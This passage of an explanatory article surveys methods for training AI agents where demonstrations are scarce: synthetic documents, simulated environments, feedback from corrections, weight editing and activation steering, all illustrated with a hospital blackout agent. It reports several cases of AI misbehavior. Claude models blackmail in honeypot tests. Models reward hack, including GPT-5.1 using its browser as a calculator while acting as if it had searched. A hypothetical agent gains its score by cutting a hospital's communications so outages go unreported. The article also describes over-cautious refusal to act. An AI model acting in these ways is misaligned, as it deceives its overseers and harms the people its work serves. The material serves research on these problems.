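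Documents gave more protection against bad examples when the researchers repeated Li and colleagues' office experiment. Replacing 2% of Qwen2.5's good examples with bad ones raised misbehavior from 6% to 31% in the model trained on documents. Without documents, misbehavior was 65%. With 20% bad examples, the model trained on documents misbehaved as often as the original model.

### Rules that nobody demonstrates

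The trading experiment also included a test closer to the hospital network's problem. Baines and colleagues wrote documents describing all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew, but their fine-tuning demonstrations included only cases decided by five of them. All the demonstrations now clearly favored the charter. On cases that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time, up from 19% without charter documents, and Gemma 3 27B did so 37% of the time, up from 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

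Even this overstates what description alone can do, because many of the documents contained worked examples. A memo might list four crews with their records and explain which one should get the voyage. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two undemonstrated rules with general discussion, the benefit shrank on both models. They report the reduction as a factor of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but don't make clear whether these figures are the share of the benefit lost or the share left.

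A separate experiment on the smaller Gemma 3 12B is easier to interpret. The fine-tuning examples were again ambiguous, and the experiment measured how often the model put the charter before profit. The model did so 22% of the time without charter documents, 65% with the usual documents, and 37% with documents that contained no worked examples. Description alone therefore provided about a third of the benefit.

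Demonstrating part of a job can even make a model less likely to apply what it has read about the rest. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules, and wrote documents about all of them. After reading these, GLM-4.5-Air applied four of the rules in 74.6% of the problems that called for them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on correct programs that used only the other four. Its rate on the first four fell to 67.8% after 256 training examples and to 49.6% after 1,024. For a smaller Gemma model, the rate fell from 47.7% to 9.2%.

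Most of these results come from a single training run in simple, artificial settings. The researchers expect that leading developers have better methods than the published ones, which the hospital network would be using.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

A developer who checked the trading clerk by asking it questions would have missed the problem. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew its rules equally well and claimed about equally often to put rules before profit. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with reinforcement learning quoted the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

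Google DeepMind saw the same gap with Gemini, whose early document-trained models could list the intended traits before they showed them reliably in conversation. More encouragingly, Kutasov and colleagues found that, across their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when they asked what it thought than when they asked what Claude thought, so it had not fully taken on the character it could describe.

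Knowledge a model gains from documents can also fail to affect what it learns in later training. Earlier work found that models that learn to reward hack can become worse in unrelated ways, and that telling a model during training that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection from documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then rewarded the model for cheating on programming tasks.

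The model trained on the documents described reward hacking favorably, defended that view in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it scored higher on a combined measure of misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models that had learned to cheat without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A prompt that excused the cheating during training did prevent the wider misbehavior. In a second experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat took on those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an existing one.

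### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement makes sense if documents give a model expectations, which later training then confirms, contradicts or leaves alone. A simplified calculation shows how this could produce both of the trading clerk's scores. Suppose the model is weighing two explanations of its training, that clerks follow the charter and that they follow profit. Then

odds after fine-tuning = odds after the documents × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n

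where r for each example is the probability that a charter-following clerk would make that choice, divided by the probability that a profit-seeking clerk would. In an ambiguous example, both would choose the same crew, so r is 1 and even 8,000 such examples leave the odds where the documents put them. Suppose the documents set the odds at 1,000 to 1 for the charter, and each conflicting example has an r of 1/10. Three conflicting examples then bring the odds to even, and 164 bury the charter completely.

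Neural networks don't literally do this calculation, and it matches their behavior only loosely. For example, a model trained on documents about profit still chose profit 46% of the time after 164 examples that favored the charter. But the calculation explains why documents had a strong effect in the cheese experiment, where the chats were consistent with more than one motive, and a weak effect against a few clear examples. It also fits the results for the two undemonstrated rules. "Follow the charter" and "follow these five rules" explained the demonstrations equally well, so only the documents could teach the model to prefer the charter, and they only partly succeeded.

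The kind of later training also matters. Li et al. and Kutasov et al. followed their documents with training that supported them or at least didn't conflict with them. OpenAI followed its documents with extensive reasoning training unrelated to safety, and most of the effect disappeared. That training didn't contradict the documents, so the calculation can't explain why the effect faded. The model's behavior may drift as its weights change.

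Jose and Stastny's distinction between new and old associations also helps. The trading charter was new to the models, whereas the link between cheating and bad character appears in a great deal of human writing. But old associations can still be weakened. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude's blackmail came partly from science fiction, their stories weakened an expectation the model had learned from published fiction.

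### Documents for the third day

Fuel rationing is a good subject for the hospital network's documents because the agent has little to unlearn about it and none of the 44 decisions would contradict whatever the documents recommend. The records don't settle why past controllers favored the largest hospital, so the documents could also explain that they did so because it had the most ventilator patients.

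The network should check those records for conflicts first. If a controller once favored the large hospital because its director complained, that one decision is more than 2% of the data. It might not do as much damage as 164 examples did, but removing it would have no downside, and adding more documents might not make up for leaving it in.

The documents should contain worked cases with numbers. For example, an engineer could describe two hospitals that each have 600 liters of diesel and can't get a delivery for ten hours. One burns 50 liters an hour and can last twelve hours. The other burns 100 and can last only six, so the agent sends it the available grid power. A case like this is a demonstration in a different format, and writing it requires someone to know the right answer. For situations that nobody can work through in advance, the network has only general descriptions, which helped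 the trading clerk much less.

Later fine-tuning on something harmless, such as the format of the agent's hourly reports, could make the agent lose part of what the documents taught. In experiments on the fine-tuning stage, de la Fuente and Conmy found that mixing the model's own answers to generic questions into the safety training from the start preserved both the trained behavior and the model's general ability, while adding them afterwards eroded the behavior. Either way, the network should test the finished agent by having it make allocations, not only by asking it about the fuel policy.

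## Practice in simulated environments

In a simulator, the agent faces the results of its own decisions, which it never does in documents or synthetic examples that describe the third night of a blackout. If it lets a hospital burn too much diesel on the first night, it has to deal with an empty tank on the second. This practice can supply the examples of recovery that the controllers' logs lack.

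### What a simulator has to supply

A simulator needs starting states, a way to work out what follows each action, other people or agents who respond, and a score. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a formal version that roboticists use, with states, actions, a transition rule that gives the next state, an observation rule that determines what the sensors show, and a reward. The observation rule is separate because an agent sees sensor readings rather than the world itself, and a reading, such as a fuel gauge's, can be wrong.

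In reinforcement learning, the simulator sets up a starting state and the agent chooses an action. The simulator computes the result, the agent chooses again, and at the end a scorer grades the whole run. In one common method, the agent tries the same starting state several times. Suppose four runs of the same simulated blackout score 40, 55, 60 and 85. The average is 60, so training makes the choices in the run that scored 85 more likely and those in the runs that scored 40 and 55 less likely.

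### Building the blackout simulator

The hospital network could build much of its simulator from engineering data, but the third day would depend on guesses:

| Part | What the network knows | What it would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Hospital sites, generators, tank sizes, usual patient numbers | Where patients and staff are after two days |
| Responses to actions | Power flows, fuel use per hour, battery life | When fuel trucks stop, how often generators fail after 60 hours of running |
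| Other people | What controllers and managers did in three blackouts | What they do when exhausted or out of reach |
| Score | Hours without power for each ventilator and operating theater | How to weigh postponed operations against risks to ventilator patients |

The guesses matter because the agent learns whatever works in the simulator. Suppose a hospital's generator has a 600-liter fuel tank and burns 50 liters an hour when the hospital is off the grid, and a simulated truck refills the tank every eight hours. The agent can leave this hospital off the grid for days without losing any points. If the last truck in a real blackout comes at hour 48, the hospital loses power at hour 60 under the same policy.

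The guess about the score is harder to correct because no measurement can show whether it is right. Doctors would have to choose the weights, and the agent would optimize for them, including any the doctors chose carelessly.

Researchers call the loss of performance between practice and reality the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define it for an agent with policy π as

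G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ_s and ψ_r are the same measure of performance in the simulator and in reality. An agent that keeps ventilators running for 98% of simulated hours and 90% of real ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. Before its first long blackout, the network can measure only the 98%.

### Domain randomization

The developer can have the simulator draw a new delivery schedule for every run, from a truck every four hours to no trucks at all. This technique, called domain randomization, varies the uncertain features of a simulator so widely that reality should fall within the range. Robotics researchers have varied textures, lighting and physics in this way. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that adding random text and distractions to training also helped language-model agents keep their performance outside their training domain.

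Training then looks for the policy with the highest average score:

J(π) = average of score(π, ξ) over settings ξ drawn from a range P

Here ξ stands for everything the simulator varies, and the developer chooses P. Since the agent doesn't know which delivery schedule applies, it does best by keeping some fuel in reserve and reacting when a truck is late. These habits would also work for a schedule that nobody had simulated. A range can be too wide, though. An agent that has practiced mostly on blackouts without deliveries may hoard diesel during an ordinary blackout and leave wards dark unnecessarily.

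A more serious problem is that the average contains no information about features that are the same in every run, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun. The blackout simulator might vary fuel, weather and patient numbers but keep every hospital's readings accurate. In a real blackout, a hospital's sensors could lose power and leave their last reading on the screen, and an agent trained on 100,000 simulated blackouts might rely on a battery level that was twelve hours old.

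Training on some kinds of variation gives a model some protection against kinds it has not seen. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to choose and call software tools. In one test, misleading names and descriptions made a tool look cheaper or faster than it was. A model trained on clean examples chose correctly 18.8% of the time. Training with typos, paraphrases and confusing duplicate tools, but no misleading descriptions, raised this to 23.0%. Including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%, so the other variations alone produced a little over a third of the improvement.

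In another test, the first tool call failed with an error such as a timeout. None of the models had trained on such errors, and the clean-trained model's accuracy fell by 31.5 percentage points. The accuracy of the model trained on all the other disturbances fell by 23.1 points, apparently because it had become more willing to retry. It gave up in 34% of its failures, compared with 47% for the clean-trained model. Persistence helps with many kinds of trouble, but checking the age of a battery reading is a more specific habit, which an agent is less likely to learn from practice with late trucks.

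### Language models that play the tools

Writing code for every tool an agent might use takes a lot of engineering, so developers often have a language model generate the tools' replies. *CM2* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to simulating tools. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses language models for the tasks, the user and the judge as well as the tools.

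In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave the simulating model each tool's description and reply format, one example run and the conversation so far. In one exchange, the agent looked up a customer whose profile wasn't in this material. The simulating model used the customer's reservation to make up a plausible email address, date of birth and membership level. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o4-mini simulated the tools and scored each run 1 for success or 0 for failure.

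The practice improved scores on benchmarks that the simulating model had no access to. On airline and retail customer service, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 23.8 to 49.3 after fine-tuning on simulated runs, and to 51.0 after reinforcement learning. On office tasks, reinforcement learning raised another small model's score from 42.6 to 49.6. Generating the simulated fine-tuning runs required real examples, but sometimes only a few. The team expanded about 5,000 customer-service examples into 90,000 and 76 office examples into 30,000.

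A model that simulates an environment can produce plausible tool replies while getting the environment's state wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models with their reasoning modes turned off. Each model received the exact state of an environment and the code of a tool, and had to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change to the state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when nothing should have changed, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should have. With exactly five changes, no model exceeded 4%.

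The test was strict, since every field had to match, including timestamps that a model can't know without running the code. But an agent often couldn't see the errors. In cases with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the runs where they got the state wrong.

Suppose the hospital agent moves 200 kilowatts from one hospital to another. The simulating model replies "transfer complete" and adds the power to the second hospital, but doesn't subtract it from the first. The simulation now has 200 kilowatts too many, and reinforcement learning will reward the agent for repeating the transfer. The network should calculate power and fuel in ordinary code and use a language model only for phone calls and written reports.

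### OpenAI's test of simulated tool replies

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how realistic simulated tools can become when the simulator has good material to work from. They used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. They wanted to forecast a new model's behavior by replaying old conversations, but they couldn't let the unreleased model act on live systems because it might have caused the harm they were trying to predict. An agent in training needs the same kinds of simulated tool replies.

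GPT-5.4 played the tools, with up to four aids:

- **The original run:** If the new model made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, including any connection failures.
- **The matching code:** The simulator had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on it.
- **Past tool replies:** It could search a database of calls and replies from other conversations.
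- **Read-only services:** It could look things up in network services without changing them.

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Every aid the team tested separately seemed to help.

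This result is impressive for long coding tasks, where a run can involve hundreds of tool calls. But a simulated ending can look real and still contain a wrong number, and a judge built on the same model as the simulator may miss the simulator's mistakes. The team also improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% depends partly on how good the judge had become.

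Nearly all the aids come from records of real use, which a new setting lacks. The hospital network has no original run of a third day, and its past replies cover only 44 hours. It does have control software and grid maps, which would be its equivalent of the matching code. Read-only access to its meters would give the simulator examples of real readings, but only from ordinary days with the power on. A blackout simulator would therefore have the right formats and equipment names but would still need to invent most of what happens.

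### What carries over to other settings

Practice can also improve behavior in settings that nobody simulated. Kutasov and colleagues tried a low-effort version, starting from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of their basic chats with harmful requests. Some of these system prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them.

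Including these environments made the model improve faster on the agentic honeypot tests. The researchers call the effect substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results. The second description seems safer. The effect fits their explanation that Claude 4's blackmail came from a gap in safety training. The unused tools are a simple form of domain randomization. The hospital network could likewise add its grid controls to ordinary safety chats without simulating a blackout.

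In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in 12 domains, from health to engineering, and each conversation had its own scoring criteria. In one example, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes. An answer scores better if it avoids updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances and tries any necessary update on a few idle robots first.

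These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The comparison model had the same starting point and amount of computing, but trained only on standard data. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models on 53 tests that they had not built from the training scenarios. The tests covered deception, reward hacking and health advice, among other things. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant.

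Two further experiments make it less likely that the model improved only because the training scenarios resembled the tests. In the first, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the second, the researchers kept the varied conversations but scored them for general helpfulness. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the trait scores, so the scoring criteria mattered more than exposure to difficult situations.

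OpenAI ran these experiments on its own models, and many of the tests are internal, but the results are still good evidence that a disposition can spread from one domain to another. Knowledge does not spread in the same way. An agent that has learned from health conversations to be candid about uncertain medical claims may well report that a battery reading is old, but it won't learn from them how long a hospital can run on 600 liters of diesel.

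### Where simulation and reality differ

Liu, Chen and colleagues sort the causes of the sim-to-real gap into four channels: observation, action, transition and reward. Old battery readings belong to the observation channel. The paper's main example is an agent that understands a request in Chinese and picks the right tool, but fills in the details in Chinese when the tool accepts only English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Hospital staff who use local nicknames for wards could cause the same problem. Small differences in what an agent observes might also lead it to mistake a real blackout for another exercise.

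The action channel covers what the agent can do and how faithfully its commands are carried out. A command to switch a power line might take effect at once in the simulator, but in a real blackout a technician may have to drive to the switch. Developers can simulate such delays during practice, or place a filter that blocks unsafe commands between the agent and the equipment.

Transition gaps arise when the world responds differently from the simulator, for example because a generator fails or a tool returns half a message. Besides randomization, roboticists use grounding, in which they learn a correction from simulated outcomes to real ones. This requires real outcomes, and the hospital network has none from a third day. Reward gaps arise when the score leaves out something that matters in use, such as cost or delay. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest using a small amount of real data to improve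 the score, which again assumes that some exists.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues measured how much disturbances in each channel lowered the accuracy of 21 models. Typos and paraphrases usually lowered it by less than 5 percentage points, confusing sets of tools mostly by 10 to 20, failed tool calls by about 30, and misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed by about 40. Larger models did not consistently handle the last two better. The Chinese requests show that observation gaps can be much larger than those created by typos, so the order would probably change with the disturbances chosen.

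### Scores that an agent can game

A simulator can match reality closely and still reward the wrong thing. If it penalizes the agent for each outage that hospitals report, the agent can improve its score by cutting power to a hospital's communications room so that the hospital cannot report outages. Domain randomization would not help, because this works in every simulated blackout. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

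Such behavior can reach released models. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They consider this a new form of reward hacking.

A fixed rule for success can also conflict with the judgment of the people it is supposed to represent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers on a benchmark that scores an agent by checking the final state of a database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. That version of the benchmark has known errors, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, an agent trained on its score would learn to produce the right database state even when that served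 the customer badly. The hospital network should have doctors read some of the highest-scoring simulated blackouts, since any tricks the agent has learned for raising its score would appear there.

### People who are too convenient

In the same study, 31 language models also played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but it did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers gave complete information at the start and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Describing these differences in a simulator's prompt made some of its habits more human but made it less like people overall.

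An agent that practices with simulated customers may learn little about real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model told to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable difference. The copy trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

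On a separate benchmark, the assistant trained with plain role-play beat the original in 55.4% of comparisons. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities, such as an impatient user, raised the win rate to 61.3%, still below the 68.4% reached with the fine-tuned simulator. A larger role-playing model brought no clear further gain. Data about real people improved the simulated users more than greater general ability did.

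If the blackout simulator were too easy, the hospital manager would call with exact patient numbers and the fuel level in liters, and the duty controller would always pick up. The agent would learn that asking first has no downside. A real manager might shout that the hospital needs power now and hang up. The network has too few blackout calls to train a simulator on, but it may have years of recordings from smaller emergencies that it could use instead. It could also ask the staff who worked through the 31-hour blackout to play themselves in a few unscripted exercises.

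## Edits to outputs, weights and activations

In an unscripted exercise, the controllers would sometimes reject the agent's allocation and write a better one, and the network could train the agent on these corrections. Developers call this editing. They also use the word for changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, and for changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Edits to weights and activations need few or no demonstrations, which makes them attractive for a new setting.

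### Learning from a person's corrections

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced DITTO, a method that learns from fewer than ten demonstrations. These can be a person's corrections of the model's drafts, unlike in critique and revision, where the model corrects itself. DITTO assumes that the person's version is better than anything the model would write, so every attempt by the model yields another comparison:

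1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write several new responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Rank the demonstrations above all of these responses, and responses from later versions of the model above those from earlier versions.
4. Train on pairs drawn from the ranking, then return to step 2.

With seven demonstrations and ten attempts at each, one round produces 70 comparisons between a person and the model. For a prompt x with a better response b and a worse response w, training reduces

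loss = −log σ(α log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] − α log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability from the copy saved after step 1, α is a scaling constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favors the better response more strongly than the saved copy did. Keeping that copy fixed matters with so few examples. When Shaikh and colleagues updated it every round, the win rate on one test dropped from 70.1% to 45.8%.

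"Show, Don't Tell: Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback" tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 writers, with seven texts from each writer for training. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons, about 12 percentage points more than fine-tuning alone.

In a separate study, 16 people each wrote four emails as demonstrations, often by editing a draft from GPT-4. They then compared emails written for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them:

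| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the same emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

Many participants were PhD students who were used to prompting models, so their own prompts were a serious competitor.

### Why success with style says little about safety

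A writing style shows in almost every sentence, so four emails contain a lot of evidence about it, and a reader can quickly tell whether a fifth sounds right. Safe behavior, by contrast, may depend on one decision in four days. DITTO could turn the 44 recorded decisions into thousands of comparisons, but they would all come from the same two days and would still fit the rule "send power to the largest hospital".

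The ranking could make this worse. If a controller favored the large hospital and the agent proposed an equally safe allocation that favored a smaller one, DITTO would train the agent away from its own proposal. Penalizing a good alternative does little harm in an email, because the goal is to sound like one particular person.

Shaikh and colleagues also found that the trained models lost some general skills. When asked for a program, they often responded, "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers solved this by switching off the weights DITTO added for tasks other than the one it had trained the model on. This fix would be harder to use with the hospital agent, which needs its general skills and its special training in the same decision.

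Corrections are more useful when the controllers make them during simulated blackouts, because they then cover situations caused by the agent's own mistakes, as in Ross and colleagues' method. The controllers can also explain the facts behind each correction.

### Changing one association in the weights

Suppose the agent has learned from old documents that a hospital has a 600-liter fuel tank, but the hospital has since installed a 900-liter one. A weight edit is meant to change this association without changing anything else.

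The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model stores a fact, they scrambled the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". States in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a large effect. ROME therefore treats a weight matrix in one of these layers as a lookup table. A vector representing the subject, called the key, goes in, and a vector carrying facts about it, called the value, comes out. The edit is

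W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the matrix before the edit, and W′ is the matrix after it.
- k is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with its name.
- v is the new value. An optimizer searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general idea of the subject as little as possible.
- C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, limits the effect on other stored associations.
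- Λ is the difference between the wanted and current outputs, scaled so that k now produces exactly v.
- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

For a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Input | Output before | Output after |
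|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap with the target | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), partial overlap | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The target changes as intended and the unrelated input stays the same, but the overlapping input changes too. If two hospitals in the same group have similar keys, editing one hospital's tank size could also change the tank size the agent associates with the other.

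On 10,000 test facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so an agent edited this way may give the right tank size for a hospital but omit that hospital when asked which ones have 900-liter tanks.

### Related facts and repeated edits

At 50 liters an hour, the new tank lasts 18 hours, but the edited agent may still plan for 12. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), editing a fact often fails to change a model's answers to questions that depend on it. In the paper's own experiments, which updated facts through further fine-tuning, a model could give the new answer but still accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify them.

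*CRANE* (2026) studied edits to models that reason in writing and also process images. Methods that changed the weights enough for an edit to generalize also destroyed the format of the model's reasoning. Methods that avoided deep changes preserved the reasoning, but their edits did not generalize.

Occasionally a single edit ruins the whole model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduced a known case in which ROME edits a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The denominator of Λ and the size of the weight change were both outside their usual ranges by a factor of about a thousand. A denominator close to zero makes Λ very large, so a developer can catch such edits by checking the size of the update.

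Damage from many edits is harder to notice. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to each of two 7-billion-parameter models, using several methods with mostly published settings. In three of five combinations of model and method, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to the level of guessing. The models still gave the new answer for every edited fact, and their answers about neighboring facts looked normal, so they would have passed the usual tests of editing.

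A more important result for the hospital agent is that editing can make a model worse at deciding which documents to believe, even about unedited facts. Anand tested this with questions that came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. After 1,000 edits made by cautious fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 59% to 47%, though its MMLU score was unchanged. Accuracy fell to 45% after edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several layers at once. Random weight changes of the same size did almost no harm on Anand's main measure of this judgment. An agent with 1,000 corrected facts might know every tank size and still trust a twelve-hour-old fuel report over a new one.

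Newer methods do better on the usual measures. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts new facts in a memory component and reports that they stay accessible through 5,000 edits, with unrelated knowledge largely preserved. Anand's damaged models also did well on measures like these, so such results don't show whether a model's judgment is preserved. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches each change through a story and practice in reasoning about it, which makes editing more like training on synthetic documents. Stories worked better than bare statements of fact in all its comparisons, and over five batches of edits, models forgot only a little of what they had learned earlier.

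Facts that keep changing should not be stored in the weights. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes a model editor that had to record who was the world's richest person at different times. Its later edits overwrote earlier ones because it could not represent when each answer was true. Fuel levels change every hour, so the agent should read them from a meter.

### Steering with a direction

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

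h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a direction associated with some behavior, and α sets the strength and sign of the edit. Setting α to zero restores the original model.

Developers find v by comparing activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the method for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. One set of prompts brings out the trait and another suppresses it. A judge model keeps only coherent responses that show or suppress the trait as intended. The vector is the average activation for responses that show the trait minus the average for those that suppress it. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but in a two-dimensional example, if cautious responses averaged (3, 1) and reckless ones (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), and steering with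 α = 0.5 would move an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 4).

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this needs only a description of the trait in words, so the hospital network could build a caution vector without any records from a blackout. The directions also seem to be a basic part of the model, because in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' experiments, vectors from a checkpoint less than 1% of the way through pretraining still steered the finished assistant.

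Steering works much better for some behaviors than for others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting, but it did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting at making a model act as a professional such as a doctor. Acting as a good blackout controller is surely more like acting as a doctor than like showing a single trait such as hallucination.

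### When a direction means something else

A caution vector derived from everyday prompts would probably capture hesitating, adding warnings and declining to act. In a blackout, declining to act leaves power going where it went the day before, which may be the most dangerous choice available. The vector would still make the agent more cautious in the everyday sense, and patients could die as a result.

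Experiments show milder versions of this. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four small models towards or away from seven behaviors. A sycophancy vector made from political questions and tested on questions about language research, or the reverse, nearly always pushed in the right direction, but the typical effect was less than half as large as when the topics matched. The hallucination vector worked on multiple-choice questions but failed in free writing, where steering in either direction made the models hallucinate slightly more.

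*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant share of inputs. Building the vector from the network's real blackout records might not help, because they contain only 44 decisions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors built from different random sets of 5 to 30 examples of the same kind varied widely.

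Steering also affects abilities and behavior that nobody meant to change. Raj chose strengths intended to lower scores on three general tests by at most 3 percentage points. On new questions, 40 of 55 settings still changed the behavior and stayed within that limit. But accuracy on a separate mathematics test fell by 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only a quarter of cases. A drop that large would be unacceptable in an agent that has to calculate how long diesel will last.

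Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found in *SteeringSafety* that steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites work in which behaviors interfered with each other even when their steering directions were at right angles.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

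Developers can also change activations during fine-tuning to influence what the model learns from its examples. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would teach that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it. The developers remove the vector after training.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examines what else this kind of steering changes. Steering with a hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests against one Qwen model from 72.3% to 4.4%, but reduced hallucination itself far less. The fine-tuning data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have undone that damage. Steering with a sycophancy vector raised the success rate against a Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%, although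 results on another safety test improved. General-knowledge scores changed little in either case, so they did not reflect these shifts.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction instead of adding one. If u is a vector of length 1 that represents the concept, the model trains with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

which deletes the part of the activation that lies along u. This looks like a good answer to the ambiguity in the hospital records. The developer could delete the concept of hospital size while the agent trains on the 44 decisions, leaving it to learn from the number of patients on ventilators. No extra demonstrations would be necessary.

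Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that someone has to know in advance which concept to delete, and that the model may need that concept for legitimate reasons. For example, an agent that can't represent a hospital's size will plan fuel badly, because large hospitals burn more diesel.

An alternative, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once and finds the main direction in which its weights changed. It then discards that model and trains again, blocking weight changes along that direction but leaving existing knowledge intact. On data that teaches a model to write insecure code, GRASP removed all the misbehavior that normally spreads to unrelated questions and kept 98% of the coding performance. Its mathematical guarantee assumes a complex task and gets stronger with more examples. If the examples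 are 44 similar decisions, the main direction could just as easily be the task itself.

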